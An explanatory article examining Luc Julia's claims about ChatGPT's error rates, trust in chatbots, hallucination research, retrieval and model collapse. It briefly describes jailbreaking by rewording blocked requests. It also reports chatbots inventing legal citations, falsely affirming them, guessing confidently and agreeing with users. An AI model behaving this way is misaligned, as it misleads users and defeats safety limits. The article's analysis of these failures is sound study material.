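# Luc Julia on ChatGPT's errors, trust in chatbots and the energy cost of generative AI

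## Who Luc Julia is and what he has said about ChatGPT

Luc Julia is a French-American computer scientist who worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri and later became chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault. In France he is also a regular public critic of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Much of his criticism concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Julia says that ChatGPT gets a large share of its answers wrong, that people should not rely on general chatbots for facts, and that these systems use too much electricity and water.

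Julia was born in Toulouse, studied mathematics and computer science at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris, and earned his doctorate at the engineering school Télécom Paris. According to Télécom Paris' *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault*, he started work in 1994 at SRI International, a Californian research institute, where he created the Computer Human Interaction Center. He then helped launch the speech-recognition company Nuance Communications and co-founded several start-ups in Silicon Valley. A promotional biography from the speaker agency Champions Speakers dates the doctorate to 1995 and adds that he worked on gesture recognition as a student. His research background is therefore in how people address machines by voice and gesture, a field related to the language models he now criticises.

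His exact share in Siri is less clear. A start-up, Siri Inc., wrote the original program; Apple bought the company and released Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. In *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020), an interview on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, Julia explains how the back end took shape at Apple. An online profile, me.sh's *Dr. Luc JULIA*, also places his contribution during his time at Apple, which would put it after the purchase. "One of the people who built Siri" is a safe description. Event organisers sometimes call him "the designer of Siri", which sounds as though he did it alone.

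The radio journalist Colombain (2019) noted in *Luc Julia : "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais"* that by January 2019 Julia was vice-president for innovation at Samsung and ran its AI research laboratory. He became Renault's chief scientific officer in May 2021, if me.sh has the date right. Many out-of-date biographies still list that post as current. La Lettre's *Comment François Provost efface l'héritage IA de Luc Julia chez Renault* (2026), published on 9 October, puts his departure ten months earlier, around December 2025, and attributes it to a falling-out. The new chief executive, François Provost, had less affinity with him than the previous one, Luca de Meo. Renault has since removed the post from its organisation chart.

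### AI as a box of tools

Julia made his name as a sceptic with *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (2019, "Artificial intelligence does not exist"), written with the novelist Ondine Khayat. Its opening lines trace everything to an "immense malentendu", a huge misunderstanding, at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The book's thesis is less extreme than its title. The trade outlet ActuIA explained when it came out that Julia distinguishes the AI of Hollywood films from real AI, which he would rather call "augmented intelligence". His second book on AI, *IA génératives, pas créatives* (2025), extends the argument to ChatGPT and similar systems, saying that they generate content but that creativity comes from people.

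Julia stated this view most fully in a talk on 9 December 2025 at the Franklin school in Paris. *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (2025) is an attendee's two-page summary of it. Julia spoke of artificial intelligences in the plural and described them as a toolbox, in which a hammer drives nails better than a hand but the person holding it still decides what to hit. He counted Pascal's adding machine of 1642 as the first AI. After it came the expert systems of the 1960s to 1990s, which ran on hand-written logical rules, then programs that learn statistically from data, and since about 2020 generative systems for the general public. He said each statistical generation differs from the one before mostly in the amount of data it uses: 100,000 to a million pieces for early machine learning, 10 to 100 million for deep learning, and a billion to a trillion for generative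 AI.

In a brief philosophical part of the talk, Julia argued that "intelligence" is an ambiguous word and that in "artificial intelligence" it means information, as it does in "intelligence service". Statistical models built from data are information, in his view, so there is nothing intelligent about them.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. The organisers of the Dartmouth meeting clearly used "intelligence" to mean an ability, because they proposed to make machines simulate learning and other features of it. Inferring what a system can do from how it is made also requires a further premise, which the summary does not contain. Julia himself does not seem to hold to the argument strictly, since in the same talk he called the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 an intelligent machine in one specific domain. These objections do not affect his more practical claim that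 machines do best at narrow jobs and that people remain responsible for how they use them. His case against ChatGPT rests on that claim and does not depend on the word "intelligence".

### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

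$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 runs.

Suppose the prompt (the user's request) asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.05, numbers invented for illustration. A weighted draw will then produce "Sydney" about one time in twenty. Once "Sydney" is in the text, every later round builds on it, and the next sentence may well describe the harbour. With an obscure question, such as the title of a little-known engineer's thesis, the probability may be spread thinly over dozens of plausible titles. The loop still picks one, without checking it against the world, and a false title appears in the same fluent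 prose as a true one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model will abstain, or decline to answer, only if its developers have trained it so that "I don't know" becomes a probable continuation.

Training is the one-off computation that sets the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the model assign a probability $p$ to each token that actually comes next, and calculates a penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty is 0.69 for a correct token that got probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one that got 0.01. The program then adjusts all the internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Developers then use further rounds of training to turn this text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions.

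Inference happens after training, each time someone sends a prompt. The model's internal numbers stay fixed, and it only runs the prediction loop. A chatbot may first search the web and give the model what it finds, so that the prediction starts from both the question and a retrieved document. Many recent systems write out long intermediate reasoning before the visible answer, which often improves the answer and always adds rounds of prediction. Two people who both asked ChatGPT can therefore have used quite different systems, with different amounts of computation and different odds of a correct reply.

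Answering users accounts for a significant share of a popular chatbot's energy use, so Julia is right to talk about the energy used by individual requests. Engineers commonly estimate that a model with $N$ internal numbers needs about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token of training text and about $2N$ per token at inference. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as handling $3D$ tokens for users. If $D$ is one trillion, the top of Julia's range, inference matches training after three trillion tokens, or ten billion answers of 300 tokens each. Julia put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a month, which makes ten billion answers about eleven per person. Leading models now train on well over a trillion tokens, but even ten times as much text raises the break-even point to only about 110 answers per person.

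### The record of his statements

Julia has commented publicly on ChatGPT since at least March 2023, when he argued on the podcast of the trade site AI Business that people should not use it for search.

Julia is blunter in *There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI* (2025), an interview published on 24 February 2025 by Delano, an English-language magazine in Luxembourg. The magazine was introducing him as a headline speaker at an economics conference there the following month. The headline quotes Julia. It is good evidence of his general attitude but not of his reasoning, because an editor chose the quotation for its punch. He objects to very large, do-everything systems, and OpenAI is his example of a company that builds one.

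On 18 June 2025 he appeared before the economic affairs committee of the French Senate. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the official notice, lists him as designer of Siri, specialist in AI and scientific director of Renault. The notice is good evidence for the date, the setting and the credentials under which senators heard him, but not for what he said. The hearing was to be broadcast live, with the video available afterwards. Twelve days later he was due to open a public conference on regulating generative AI. Assas Université's *Réguler l'IA* (2025), the conference programme, describes him more carefully as "one of the designers" of Siri. Within two weeks, a parliamentary committee and a university had both presented him as an authority on generative AI, largely because of his work on a voice assistant from 2011. That standing helps explain why his figures are repeated and why a public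 dispute broke out in 2025 over his own accuracy.

The details of Julia's claims come from his Franklin talk of December 2025, given at about the time he left Renault. He told his audience that generative AI had reached 100 million people in two months, faster than any earlier technology, and that mistakes soon followed, giving a lawyer's court pleading as an example. He expected the mistakes to multiply because AI systems increasingly learn from text that other AI systems wrote. He gave an error rate for ChatGPT of 40% and a figure for the water that a handful of requests consumes. He also said that what people generate with AI belongs to them, which is too simple (American courts have refused copyright to a work with no human author), and pointed to the copyright lawsuits by the New York Times against OpenAI and by Getty Images against Stability AI. Finally, he described jailbreaking, the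 practice of rewording a forbidden request until the system complies. He recalled that in November 2022 anyone could ask ChatGPT how to make a bomb. OpenAI then blocked such questions, but rephrasing still gets around the block.

All of this comes from one listener's notes, which contain errors. The listener dates the 40% figure to "septembre 2005", seventeen years before ChatGPT existed, clearly meaning September 2025, and writes the name of one technical method correctly as "RAG" in one place but as "PAG" in another. The listener also reports Julia calling generative AI an evolution and not a revolution in use, then a few lines later describing its adoption as the fastest in the history of technology. He may have said both, or the listener may have run two remarks together. The notes are good evidence for the themes of the talk and their order. They are much less reliable for exact numbers,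 where a one-digit error could go unnoticed, and for the conditions Julia attached to those numbers.

The latest item is Jean Robin's video interview *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026), posted on 11 November 2026 by AgoraVox, a French platform for contributed articles and videos. The title, which means "Elon Musk has been lying since 2014", shows that Julia has not softened his manner since leaving Renault, though it does not concern ChatGPT's answers.

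Much of Julia's message stayed the same over the seven years from the first book to that interview. The 2019 book and the 2025 talk both open with 1956, the book with that year's misunderstanding and the talk with its definition. His preference for "augmented intelligence" in 2019 and his comparison of AI to a hammer in 2025 both express the idea that the machine extends a person who stays in charge. In February 2025 he expressed his dislike of giant general systems. In December he recommended smaller systems specialised on trusted data, telling the Franklin audience that these make very few errors, while AIs that do everything make a great many.

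Julia's target and type of argument have changed, though. In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the publisher's blurb addressed readers afraid that wicked robots would take over, and Colombain presented the book as a reply to the marketing around AI. Julia was then mostly telling people that the technology was less than they feared or hoped, which is a claim about words and expectations and is hard to test. By late 2025 he was talking about a product with hundreds of millions of users, and he gave figures for the percentage of wrong answers, the litres of water used and the ratio between a chatbot request and a Google search. Those figures can be right or wrong regardless of what one thinks of the word "intelligence".

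## How often ChatGPT is wrong: Julia's percentages and what they measure

Julia told his Franklin audience in September 2025 that ChatGPT has an error rate of 40%. An accuracy ("pertinence" in French) of 64% is also attributed to him. An error rate depends on the questions and on how errors are counted as much as on the model, so neither figure is a fixed property of ChatGPT. The error rate can go from 5% to 40% without any change in what the model writes.

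### What counts as an error

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions. Each reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy is the share of right replies and the error rate is the share of wrong ones, so the two add up to 100% only if the model never abstains. One model might answer everything and get 64 right and 36 wrong. A more cautious model might abstain on 30 questions and get 62 right and 8 wrong. The cautious model has the lower accuracy, 62% against 64%, but it makes fewer than a quarter as many errors and is right 89% of the time when it answers. Someone looking up facts should prefer it, although a ranking by accuracy would put it second.

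"Hallucination" does not mean quite the same as "error" either, because an unsupported statement counts as a hallucination even when it is true. If a chatbot summarises a court filing and correctly adds that the judge was born in Ohio, a strict grader will mark a hallucination because the filing does not mention it, but a quiz grader would accept the statement as correct.

Then there is the length of the answer. Suppose an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 96% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is

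$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$$

so about a third of such answers contain an error. At 95% per claim the result is 0.60. "5% of its claims are wrong" and "40% of its answers contain an error" can therefore describe exactly the same text. Real errors tend to bunch, since one false statement leads to others, and bunching leaves more answers clean for the same number of false claims. The gap between the two ways of counting is still large.

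The choice of questions matters at least as much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. But when they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search, each gave a different plausible title, and none had the right title or year. The same model would therefore score very differently on a test of well-known facts than on a test of obscure ones.

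### Where the two figures may come from

The 64% is less firmly documented than the 40%, which at least one listener wrote down. The 64% resembles the average accuracy that Yejin Bang and colleagues in Hong Kong reported for ChatGPT in February 2023, across several kinds of reasoning task. A survey from the same spring, *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (2023), evidently describes this evaluation. It covered eight kinds of language task, using 23 public datasets and some new material that combined text with other media. ChatGPT did well on analogies and on causal and commonsense reasoning. It was better at deduction than at induction, and poor at mathematical, temporal and spatial reasoning and at questions that require several steps.

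Because the results are so uneven, their average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and would fall with more spatial puzzles or rise with more analogies. It also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT answers ordinary questions correctly, because few people use a chatbot to solve spatial puzzles. The study's date is a bigger problem. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a study from February 2023 can only have tested the first generation of ChatGPT. If the 64% does come from that study, it fairly described one weakness of a new product, but it was more than two years out of date by Julia's Senate hearing in June 2025.

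In August 2025 the French philosophy YouTuber Monsieur Phi published a long video criticising the technical claims Julia had been making to audiences about AI. He also disputed how Julia's role in creating Siri had been presented. These criticisms do not settle whether the 64% figure describes ChatGPT, which depends on what the researchers tested and when.

The 40% figure is more recent and harder to dismiss. The notes of the Franklin talk include no source for it, but it could come from either of two tests from about that time. One is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard prompts chatbots about false claims already in circulation and measures how often the chatbots repeat them. This is a sensible way to test whether chatbots repeat propaganda, but it is deliberately hard because every question is about something that misleads people. The resulting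 error rate will normally be well above the rate for everyday questions.

The other candidate is *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), which tested three tools on newsroom work: ChatGPT running GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that retrieves passages from the user's documents and cites them. The researchers collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked the tools five questions, from very broad to very specific, giving them 10, 100 or all 300 documents to work from. One of the researchers reviewed the answers sentence by sentence.

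Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT, 40% for Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. ChatGPT's rate matches Julia's number exactly, but according to the description of the method, it is based on only ten answers, four of them faulty, because ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents. (The results section gives six out of fifteen, apparently because Hagar and colleagues swapped ChatGPT's counts with Gemini's. The percentage is the same either way, and the paper's other totals fit four out of ten.) With a sample of ten, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Hagar and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings as directional.

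The kinds of errors the study counted matter even more. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. Mostly they overinterpreted, for instance by describing a document as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it supported that, or by presenting one senator's opinion as fact. Some errors were worse. ChatGPT, for example, presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited. A journalist should worry about all of these errors, but the study found nothing like four answers in ten giving the wrong date or capital, which is what a listener who hears "40% errors" will probably imagine.

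Julia's figure may have come from either test or from somewhere else, but neither test supports it as a general statement about ChatGPT. The 64% and 40% figures also don't show that ChatGPT got slightly worse, from 36% wrong to 40%, because one would come from reasoning puzzles and the other from planted falsehoods or document summaries.

### Why a model guesses

Julia's underlying complaint, that ChatGPT states falsehoods with confidence, is better supported. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, attribute the problem to the initial training on text and to what developers reward afterwards.

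They begin with a task that is easier than writing, which is judging. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half drawn at random from a set $E$ of plausible falsehoods, and have a program label each one valid or false. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement: label a statement valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of falsehoods. Now consider a falsehood that the model labels valid. The model will write that falsehood with a probability above $1/|E|$, but in the mixture it has a weight of only half that. So a mistake of this sort does at least twice as much damage in writing as in judging. The full result is

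$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the probability that the model writes a falsehood. $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which ordinary training tends to keep small.

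For example, no pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so a model that never saw the date in training can only guess whether "her birthday is 8 March" is true. It will be wrong half the time, and doubling that rate gives 100%, so almost any date it writes will be false. The researchers also derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many more the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage, even if every sentence in the text was true.

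Other errors have other causes, and better models can remove them. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as tokens of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. More reasoning would not help a model give a stranger's birthday, because it has to look the date up or abstain.

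The second step concerns abstaining. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores none. Over 100 such questions, guessing gains about 30 points and produces about 70 false statements, which carry no penalty. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests also tune them to present guesses as answers.

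Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75% the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, a slip), and the incentives change as follows.

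| Model's chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no deduction | Expected score for answering, 3-point deduction | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for the same reason. AI developers mostly have not done this. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers reviewed graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

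According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training also often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, so a model can earn a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. This explanation does not depend on benchmarks, and it puts more of the responsibility on developers. OpenAI's researchers therefore have an obvious reason to stress how the industry scores models, but their arithmetic is correct.

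Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build by connecting a database of questions and answers to a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. They disagree largely because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, including "I don't know". For someone using a chatbot, though, an abstention is a very different failure from an invented court case, and the proof gives no reason to think that a model has to invent the case.

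Evidence also suggests that models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models gave reasonably accurate probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities matched its results closely after the first stage of training and less closely after the later one. A high rate of confident error therefore comes partly from how companies train and score their models, and they can lower it without making the models more knowledgeable.

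### Whether the figures still hold

Later studies confirm that the problem was real in 2025, but their figures differ. Journalists assessed AI assistants' answers to questions about the news for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found significant problems in a large share of them. The standard was demanding, since an answer could fail because of its sourcing even if its facts were right. The result is therefore a poor measure of how often the assistants get facts wrong, though it is a good measure of whether a news organisation would publish their answers.

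Researchers at Washington State University ran a test closer to an exam. They gave ChatGPT hypotheses from published research and asked it whether the findings had supported them. It did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024. Accuracy on a yes-or-no task is inflated, however, because guessing alone gets half the answers right. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$, so a score of 75% would mean that it could answer only half without guessing. Julia could fairly say that this test overstates ChatGPT's reliability, whereas NewsGuard's understates it.

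24matins' *Même avec un abonnement payant, ChatGPT peut encore vous raconter n'importe quoi* (26 November 2026) reports that even with the newer GPT-6, ChatGPT still invents sources, misreads ambiguous requests, loses track of instructions in long conversations and tends to agree with the user. This supports Julia's warning that errors persist, including for paying customers, but it doesn't show whether they affect 4% of answers or 40%.

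The general form of his claim is still common in France. On 1 December 2026, the parliamentary television channel LCP published a clip in which the neuropsychologist Sylvie Chokron said that an AI answer has a strong chance ("de fortes chances") of being false. Imperatrice (2026) replied the next day on the technology site Numerama, in *Sur LCP, cette neuropsychologue nous explique qu'une réponse d'IA*, that hallucinations exist but that such a generalisation does not account for the question, the model and the tools the model can use.

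The same objection applies to Julia's percentages. The 64%, if it comes from the Hong Kong study, describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI replaced long ago. The 40% was a believable result for ChatGPT on certain difficult tasks in the late summer of 2025, but it was never the share of all its answers that were wrong. It is not evidence about GPT-6 in December 2026, because both of the tests that might be its source were run on earlier models.

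## Whether to trust a chatbot's answer: Julia's advice and his remedies

Julia's advice to users would make sense at an error rate of 40% or of 10%. Put together from his talks and interviews, his reasoning has four steps:

1. General chatbots make many errors.
2. Their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones, so a user cannot spot the errors by reading.
3. People should therefore not rely on an answer they have not checked.
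4. Systems specialised on trusted data make far fewer errors, so people who need facts should prefer them.

Whether the first step holds depends on which test one looks at, but the second is easier to defend. *Hallucinations de l'IA* (Claessens, 2026) gives examples of typical hallucinations: a study that does not exist, an invented quotation, and a falsehood presented as obvious.

### The lawyer and the invented cases

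Julia's example at the Franklin school was a lawyer's pleading. He almost certainly meant *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit by a passenger who said a serving cart had injured his knee. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and cited six decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the cases were in the standard legal databases. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

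There have been similar cases. According to a news report from early 2024 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen gave his own lawyer false citations from Google's Bard. The same report describes a Stanford test of direct questions about federal court cases, in which GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, hallucinated 69% of the time. The models tested also tended to be overconfident and often failed to correct a false premise in the question. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about invented material, which had reached several hundred by the end of 2025. The list gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many chatbot-assisted filings were sound, but it does show that trained professionals with databases at hand still fail to check chatbots' answers.

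### When an answer is worth checking

"Often wrong" does not lead straight to "do not trust", because checking takes time and many errors are harmless. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error nobody notices, and $c$ the cost of checking. If a check reliably finds errors, it is worth making when

$$p \times L > c$$

The costs below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact amounts.

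| Question | Cost of an unnoticed error | Cost of checking | Expected loss at 40% | Expected loss at 1% | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film's release year, for a chat | €1 | €0.50 | €0.40 | €0.01 | No |
| The last train home | €60 | €1 | €24 | €0.60 | Only at 40% |
| A case cited in court | €5,000 | €10 | €2,000 | €50 | Yes |

The difference between a 40% and a 1% error rate changes what a sensible person does only in the train example. The answer about the film is not worth checking even at Julia's figure. The court citation needs checking even if the chatbot is right 99 times in 100, and a brief with ten such citations would still have nearly a 10% chance of containing a false one.

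The relevant $p$ is also the chance of error on the specific question, with the model and tools being used. A user who knows that obscure titles and exact quotations are risky can check those and skip the rest. Imperatrice therefore objects to blanket warnings, because people who hear only that AI is probably wrong miss the advice that would help them.

Schwartz's mistake shows a gap in the simple rule, because he did check, in a way, but by asking the same chatbot that had made the error. If a check catches only a share $d$ of errors, its benefit falls to $p \times d \times L$, and asking the same chatbot again may bring $d$ close to zero. ChatGPT also tends to agree with its user, which 24matins still reports with GPT-6, and this makes such a check even weaker. Opening the cited decision in a legal database is a better check because it is independent of the chatbot.

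Knowing that a machine wrote a text does not protect people much either. Loupia (2026), in *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé*, describes experiments in which hundreds of volunteers retained invented details after seeing AI-altered photographs or a false summary of an accident video. In one experiment, participants answered wrongly even though they knew that a machine had written the text. A general reminder to be careful, printed under every answer, may therefore do little. People need to look at the original before the false version becomes fixed in their memory.

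### Whether AI makes people worse at checking

In La Tribune in 2025, Julia warned that AI can make us idiots. The warning fits his view of AI as a toolbox, since the person using a tool must still be able to decide. People who hand over too much of their thinking will catch fewer errors, so $d$ in the rule falls over the years even if the chatbot improves.

Chudeau and Calvez (2026) take this worry seriously in *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, the report of a National Assembly inquiry that heard Julia near its start. They point to satellite navigation, which seems to have left people worse at finding their way and remembering landmarks. France's education inspectorate told them that pupils cannot learn to judge a text well if they never learned to write one. On this view, if a school replaced writing with checking machine text, its pupils would check it poorly.

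The evidence on chatbots is thinner. In a widely reported study, adults wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no digital tool, and those using ChatGPT showed less connectivity between brain regions, including networks linked to memory. Chudeau and Calvez point out that the sample was small and that the researchers measured brain activity only while people were using the tool. Any labour-saving device should reduce effort during a task. Julia's warning is plausible for children who never acquire a skill, but so far unproven for adults who already have it.

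### Fine-tuning, retrieval and the 99% claim

Julia told the Franklin audience that specialising an AI on trusted data, through fine-tuning or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can make it 99% accurate. The two methods work quite differently.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training by the same method on a smaller, chosen collection, such as a carmaker's repair manuals. The model picks up the manuals' vocabulary, format and typical answers, but it still can't consult them when it answers. If someone asks about a part the manuals omit, it may predict a plausible answer as before. Fine-tuning can even do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of facts it already knew and new ones. It learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it hallucinated more about what it had known before.

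RAG changes the prompt without changing the model. Software splits the trusted documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt with the question. The model can then copy a date from a passage instead of relying on its training, and the user can check the answer more easily by opening the source.

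There are still two places to go wrong. The search may miss the right passage, or bring up one that is out of date. The model may also misread a good passage or add something to it. If the search succeeds with probability $r$, and the model is right with probability $a$ when it has the passage and $b$ when it does not, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

With $r = 0.95$, $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.30$, accuracy is about 95%. If the model cannot answer at all without the passage, search and reading must each succeed about 99.5% of the time to reach 99% accuracy. Having the system decline to answer whenever its search fails is an easier way to get very few wrong answers, but it can leave many questions unanswered.

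Law is a good place to test the claim, since publishers have large, carefully edited collections and customers who pay for accuracy. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford did so in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), first released in 2024. They wrote just over 200 questions and registered their plan in advance. The set included general research questions, questions about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, simple factual questions, and questions with a false premise. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it.

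| System | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (RAG) | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (RAG) | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (RAG) | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 49% | 43% |

The remaining answers were incomplete or refusals. Retrieval helped, since all three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but none came near 99%. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it answered far fewer questions. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, hallucinations made up about one in five from Lexis+ AI and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI. The questions were harder than a typical day's work, so the tools may do better in everyday use, and the publishers have updated their products since.

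A newer comparison makes Julia's distinction between specialised and general systems less clear. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results for three legal research products and ChatGPT with web search, on about 200 questions. All four scored in the seventies overall, above the 69% scored by a group of lawyers. The legal products cited better authorities, but ChatGPT roughly matched them on accuracy. A chatbot that searches the web before answering is also doing retrieval, though from a much messier set of sources, so general systems already have some of the benefit Julia expects from specialised ones.

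His 99% may well be attainable when a chatbot has a narrow job, such as answering questions about one company's leave policy, works from a closed set of documents and is allowed to decline to answer. These tests don't support 99% as a general figure for what specialisation achieves. Even at 99%, the answer to a serious question still needs checking, as the court citation shows.

### Whether errors grow when AI learns from AI

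Julia also said that AIs learn from what other AIs produce, so errors keep increasing. Models trained this way can indeed get worse. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence per thousand, and each new model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, the next model never learns the fact, and no later model can recover it. Rare knowledge disappears first, and common phrases become more common.

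Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement data set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real text, and the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

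That last result matters because developers do not throw away the old internet each time they train a model. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple linear model where each generation replaces the data, the error after $n$ generations is $n$ times the initial one. If each generation adds its output to everything before, the error is at most the initial one multiplied by

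$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After a hundred generations, the first approach multiplies the error by 100 and the second by less than 1.64. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

Machine-written text can still do harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic and of poor quality, adding more data in the same proportions can eventually stop helping. Developers respond by filtering the data. They also deliberately train on some machine-written text. For example, they may have a model attempt mathematical problems and keep only the solutions whose final answer a program has confirmed. These solutions carry information the earlier model did not reliably have about which of its attempts were right.

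Julia's inference that machine-written text will make models worse is the weak part of his argument, because models have improved since 2022 even as such text has spread across the web. OPECST (2026), the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, introduced a hearing on 2 April 2026 by noting that the performance of language models had multiplied since 2024 and that reasoning models can correct their own errors. The hearing programme describes the direction correctly, though it is not a measurement. Julia's worry applies better to chatbots that search the web. Chudeau and Calvez describe a proliferation of parasitic fake news sites, and such a chatbot can pick up a falsehood from one of them the day it appears, without new training.

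### Laurent Alexandre's objection

On 7 April 2026 Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon turned entrepreneur and essayist, appeared before the inquiry that had earlier heard Julia. Chudeau and Calvez list him in a round table with the former education minister Luc Ferry and with Olivier Babeau, with whom Alexandre wrote a book urging young people to stop studying and learn in other ways. The Assembly's record of the session is a video. Alexandre argued that people massively underestimate what AI can already do and criticised Julia by name as too reassuring. His main example was programming, where he said models such as Anthropic's Claude already outperform many people.

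He was right about programming, and his objection weakens Julia's argument more than a dispute over percentages does. A system can make many errors and still make fewer than the people it competes with, but an audience that hears "wrong 40% of the time" will conclude that the technology is no threat to skilled work.

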